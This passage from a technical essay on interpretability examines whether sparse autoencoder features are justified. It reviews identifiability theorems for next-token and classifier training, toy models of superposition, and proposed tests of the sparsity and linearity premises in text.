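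The choice of labels can also guarantee success. Suppose the SAE has good units for only 60 of the 100 concepts, and the team concludes that the network does not represent the other 40. If the team drops those 40 from the list, the success rate rises to 100%, as it would whatever the SAE had found. Linear probes offer a partial safeguard. If a probe can accurately detect 30 of the missing concepts, the team cannot say that the network lacks that information. But those concepts could still be sums of several sources, like the edge length of a box, so the lack of good units for them would not prove that the SAE had missed an atom.

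Labels can lose their independence in less obvious ways. Thurstone could steer his rotation towards dimensions he already knew, and Daubechies and colleagues used the picture categories to arrange the scans before running ICA. If SAE researchers repeatedly adjust their designs to improve scores on the same labelled texts, a high score on those texts is no longer an independent check.

Armstrong's remedy was for researchers to say in advance how many factors they expected, what kinds, and how the factors would be related. Before training, an SAE team could likewise fix the concepts, the size and sparsity of the dictionary, and the score that counts as a match. It could also include arbitrary labels that no single unit should match, such as "any word on this list of 50 unrelated words". If the SAE matched the arbitrary labels as often as the real concepts, the matches would not be evidence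 for either.

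## Whether theories of the data and of training can supply the assumption

Researchers can try to derive the sparse generative model from facts about text and training instead of inferring it from recovered features. The argument has three steps. Text is about many things, few of which are present at any one point. Training leads a network to represent these things linearly. A layer has fewer dimensions than there are things to represent, so their directions have to overlap. If all three steps hold, researchers can conclude without using an SAE that activations are sparse mixtures.

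### Rare words and common properties

Elhage and colleagues assumed the first step. They pointed out that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King and most positions in an image don't contain a horizontal edge, and they built this sparsity into their artificial data.

Word counts support the premise without relying on a neural network. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this would make the most common token about 9% of all text, and only eight tokens would each exceed 1%. Each token in the rarer half of the vocabulary would occur less than once in 280,000 tokens. Only one token can occupy each position, so a list marking which token is present has one nonzero entry, the fewest possible. As described earlier, even a network with random weights can preserve some of this structure.

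But the same text also has descriptions that are not sparse. Suppose a vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, numbered in an arbitrary order. A description with one source per token has a single active source out of 65,536. A description that writes the token's number in binary has 16 sources, one per digit, and about 8 of them are active. Both descriptions identify the token exactly.

The properties that people would call concepts are often dense too. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, define a concept as a variable with a fixed set of possible values, and their examples include tense, plurality, sentiment and topic. Nearly every sentence has a tense. If a text has 100 such variables with two values each, and every value has its own source, then 100 of the 200 sources are active at any time. Other properties, such as names of people, are rare, so whether text is sparse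 depends on which properties the network represents.

### What next-token training determines

The second step has the most mathematics behind it. The starting point is a theorem from Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. A language model gives every token y a fixed vector g(y) and computes the probability that y comes next from

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)),

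where f(x) is the final-layer activation for the text x. The log-odds of token a against token b are therefore

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x).

Suppose two networks with M-dimensional final layers give exactly the same probabilities for every text. Their log-odds then agree for every pair of tokens. If M pairs have linearly independent difference vectors in both networks, they give M linear equations that determine one network's final-layer activation from the other's. The coefficients are the same for every text, so a single matrix converts all of one network's final-layer activations into the other's.

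For example, take two dimensions and two pairs of tokens. In the first network the difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in the second they are (1, 1) and (1, −1). If both networks give log-odds of 2 and 1 for some text, the first must have the activation (2, 1) and the second (1.5, 0.5). For any text, the second network's coordinates are half the sum and half the difference of the first network's.

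As noted earlier, multiplying a sparse mixture by a matrix gives another mixture of the same sources, so either both final layers are sparse mixtures or neither is. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for other linear properties, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

Hillar and Sommer's condition for recovering the atoms carries over to an equivalent network, because an invertible matrix keeps independent atoms independent. But the matrix can make perpendicular atoms nearly parallel, so Chen and colleagues' guarantee could apply to one network and not to its equivalent.

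Roeder's theorem compares two networks, so it concerns statistical identifiability and cannot show whether the answer is "all" or "none". It also leaves out anything in the final layer that doesn't affect the output. Marconato and colleagues extended it to networks of different widths and found that only the part of the activation that influences the probabilities has to match. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that a perfect token predictor can vary freely in directions that the output step ignores.

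### Nearly equal networks and middle layers

Real networks never give exactly equal probabilities, and near-equality is a much weaker condition. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of networks whose predictions become almost identical while their activations stay linearly unrelated. As the length of the output vectors increased from 3 to 18, the divergence between the networks' predictions (zero if they are identical) fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between their activations, after the best linear matching, never rose above 0.001.

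The construction relies on unlikely outputs. If an image is obviously a cat, lowering the probability of "spaceship" from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes the divergence but greatly changes the log-odds, which the theorem depends on. Most tokens are very unlikely to come next in most texts, so the same could happen in language models.

Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar activations in two image classifiers trained on the same photographs. In one, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other between cars and horses. This illustration is weaker than the construction because the final layers had only two dimensions and the networks' predictions differed considerably, with a divergence of about 1.13. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar activations.

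Most SAEs are trained on middle layers, which Roeder's theorem doesn't cover. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were much more alike, up to a linear map, than three earlier layers. The theorem gives reason to expect this result, but the result makes extending the theorem to the rest of the network look less promising.

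Nelson and colleagues, in their paper on statistical and structural identifiability, prove a result for middle layers under an extra condition. If the network's outputs are the same in every run, and the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, then two runs' middle-layer activations match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

c√(2L + L²),

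where c does not depend on the model. The square root is 0.14 when L is 1% and 0.46 when it is 10%, so even slight distortion weakens the guarantee.

They acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test, and cite evidence that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. But a language model's later layers have to discard information that is irrelevant to the prediction, which shrinks the distances that depend on that information. L is therefore unlikely to be small for a typical middle layer.

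### Nature as the second network

Showing that networks agree with the world, and not only with each other, requires an assumption about how the world produces data. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that each class of object has its own point v on a sphere. The hidden variables z behind each image fall near its class's point, with probability proportional to exp(κv · z), where κ controls how tightly they cluster. An unknown process then turns z into an image without losing information. They prove that the final layer of a classifier trained perfectly on such images is a linear transformation of z.

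The reason is easy to see when all classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of class a against class b are

κ(v_a − v_b) · z,

which has the same form as the log-odds in a network. The algebra from Roeder's theorem then applies, with nature in place of the second network. The linear relationship therefore comes from assuming that the log-odds are linear in z.

A different assumption would give a different result. Suppose there is one hidden variable, and it follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero for both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 for class a and 2 for class b. The true log-odds are then

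log 2 − ⅜z².

A perfect classifier would need to represent z², but it could discard the sign of z. Its final layer would still be linear in the features it receives, but not in z, the variable that produced the data.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) uses Reizinger's theorem as the first step of a three-step argument. It argues that training makes activations a linear function of the world's hidden variables, that sparse coding can then recover those variables, and that interpretability scores can check the result. The second step relies on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most K of N variables are active, a layer needs roughly K log(N/K) dimensions, ignoring a constant factor. With a million variables and 100 active, that is about 920, well within the width of current language models. This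 estimate assumes that A is known.

They also report direct evidence that features add. In a vision network, the activation for a picture of an elephant plus the activation for a picture of a pink ball came close to the activation for a picture of both. The same held for photographs of a real dog and cat. Across ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations but not in the raw pixels. The test didn't use an SAE, so it is good evidence that objects add linearly in that network, but it doesn't show how many atoms there are or how few are active.

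Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that simple addition can't fully explain the activations. A blue triangle beside a red square contains the same colours and shapes as a blue square beside a red triangle. If the atoms stood only for colours and shapes, both scenes would produce the same activation. A network that can tell the scenes apart must represent something more, perhaps with atoms for combinations such as "blue triangle".

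### Where the two theorems fail to meet

The steps in Klindt and colleagues' argument rest on incompatible assumptions. Reizinger's theorem requires the network to have as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, but under superposition it has fewer. The theorem also assumes that the hidden variables lie on a sphere, where almost every point has no zero coordinates, while sparse coding requires most coordinates to be zero. Klindt and colleagues list both problems as limitations.

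Suppose the log-odds of the next token depend on N hidden variables in N independent ways. A final layer with M dimensions can only produce log-odds that are weighted sums of the same M numbers. If M is less than N, the network cannot match the true probabilities exactly, so the proof does not apply. Nielsen and colleagues' result shows that a near match is not enough.

An exact match is possible if the hidden variables z affect the next token only through M linear combinations, Az. The proof then works, and the final layer is a linear transformation of Az. If z is sparse, this is exactly the sparse generative model. But the overlap between atoms would already be present in the statistics of text, before any network compressed them into a narrow layer.

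The theorem also doesn't cover hidden variables that don't affect the task, because Klindt and colleagues require every variable to matter for what the network is trained to do. A perfect predictor could use one direction for two causes that always have the same effect on the next token, however different they are in the world.

### Log-probabilities instead of sparse sources

Liu and colleagues start from a more realistic model of text and reach a different conclusion about what the network mixes. Hidden concepts produce both the text so far and the next token, and the concepts may depend on one another in any way. Under three conditions, the final-layer activation is approximately

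f(x) ≈ A · (log-probabilities of the concepts, given x) + b.

The first condition is the diversity requirement from Roeder's theorem. The second is that no single token reveals much about the concepts. The third is that the concepts can be inferred almost with certainty from the text so far, which seems optimistic for short passages, where the topic or tone is often still unclear.

If they are right, activations are linear mixtures of log-probabilities, which are not sparse. A concept that is almost certainly present has a log-probability near zero, while one with a probability of one in a thousand has a log-probability of −6.9. In a passage where 5 of 1,000 concepts are present, about 995 of the log-probabilities would be far from zero.

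Absorbing the difference into the constant b would not restore sparsity, because absent concepts are not all equally improbable. If every absent concept had a log-probability of −6.9, adding 6.9 to each concept's log-probability would make the absent ones zero and leave only the five present ones active. But "dog" might have a probability of one in a thousand in a passage about pets and one in a million in a tax form, which gives log-probabilities of −6.9 and −13.8. Adding 6.9 would give zero in the first passage and −6.9 in the second, although neither is about dogs.

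Liu and colleagues use sparsity to recover the concepts, but they impose it on the probabilities instead of their logarithms. They justify this choice partly by the superposition hypothesis, so although their theory supplies linearity, they still have to assume sparsity.

Other properties of the world should lead to curved representations. Klindt and colleagues give the example of an object's pose. An object that turns through a full circle returns to where it started, so a faithful representation must form a loop rather than lie along a single direction. Shi and colleagues describe a language model that represents a count along a curve, which a dictionary splits into pieces. Text refers to many quantities that vary continuously, and a theory that starts from on-or-off concepts excludes them.

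### Why rarity favours overlap

The third step explains why a narrow layer would use overlapping directions. In the model from Elhage and colleagues, each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the features to h = Wx and rebuilds them as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

and training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

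Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²,

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i. The left-hand sum rewards representing a feature, and the right-hand sum penalises overlap. In this linear version it is never worth storing more features than there are dimensions. The ReLU changes the balance by making negative overlaps harmless when only one feature is active.

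The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can store one feature perfectly and always output the average for the other, or it can store both in the same dimension, as in the earlier example, h = x₁ − x₂. Sharing causes errors only when both features are active. If each feature is independently active with probability p, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4 for storing one and p²/3 for sharing.

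| How often each feature is active | Loss from storing one | Loss from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below about 57%, and at 1% it reduces the loss by a factor of about 100. This convincingly explains why rarity would favour overlap. But the model is given its features in advance, and its loss measures how well it reconstructs each one separately, whereas a language model's training loss measures only how well it predicts tokens.

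Later work has refined the conditions. Shi and colleagues describe a related model, with independent features and a quadratic loss, in which features share dimensions only if their distributions have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Sparse features usually have such tails, but so do many features that are never exactly zero. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the original model with equally important features and finds that a network may represent all of them or only some, depending on the data and the width. A layer may therefore omit many features even when the data are perfectly sparse.

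Theory also suggests a reason why the network itself might keep few features active. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, if a single linear map must accurately read every combination of k active features, the layer's width must grow nearly as fast as k². Reading ten times as many active features would take roughly a hundred times the width. The lower bound holds only when k is small compared with the number of features, and it concerns the worst combination. If occasional errors were acceptable, more features could be active.

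The theory has passed one test that doesn't involve SAEs. Evenly spread directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so a version of the toy model predicts that loss falls in proportion to 1/m as networks get wider. According to Shi and colleagues, fits to open language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The analysis treated tokens as the features and examined only the output matrix, and it didn't establish that overlap was the cause. Elhage and colleagues predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each input, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this.

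### Checking the premise in the text

The three steps move the unverified assumption from the activations to the process that produces text. The premise is now that text has many sources, that few are active at once, and that they affect the log-odds of the next word linearly. In the earlier carpenter example, this is like arguing that the corner of the roof is square because the builder used a set square. The conclusion still depends on an assumption, but someone can check the set square without looking at the drawing.

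The claim about log-odds can be tested from a network's outputs alone. A researcher could collect passages that are French, questions, both or neither, matched as closely as possible in other respects. Suppose, compared with passages that are neither, being French raises the log-odds of one token against another by 6, and being a question raises them by 1. If the effects add, being both should raise them by 7. A rise of 9 would show that the two properties interact.

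Because log-odds are linear in the final-layer activation, effects that add in the log-odds of enough pairs of tokens must also add in that activation. The researcher could therefore test part of x = Az without fitting a dictionary. The test would not apply to the middle layers, and passing it would not show that the sources are sparse.

To test sparsity, people could label a sample of passages for thousands of concepts and count how many are present at once and how often they occur together. The result would depend on the concepts chosen, since names would look sparse and grammatical properties would not. Using software to find the topics could also be circular, because many topic models favour solutions in which each document has only a few topics. Finding few topics with such a model would be no better evidence of sparsity than the 32 active features of a TopK SAE.

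A deeper doubt is whether text has one true set of sources to count. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a generative process is controversial, "akin to positing the existence of an ideal Platonic reality". They suggest that their argument also works if features are just properties that some function extracts from the data. But many functions extract properties from text, both rare and common, so the argument would still need a reason to think that the network uses the rare ones.
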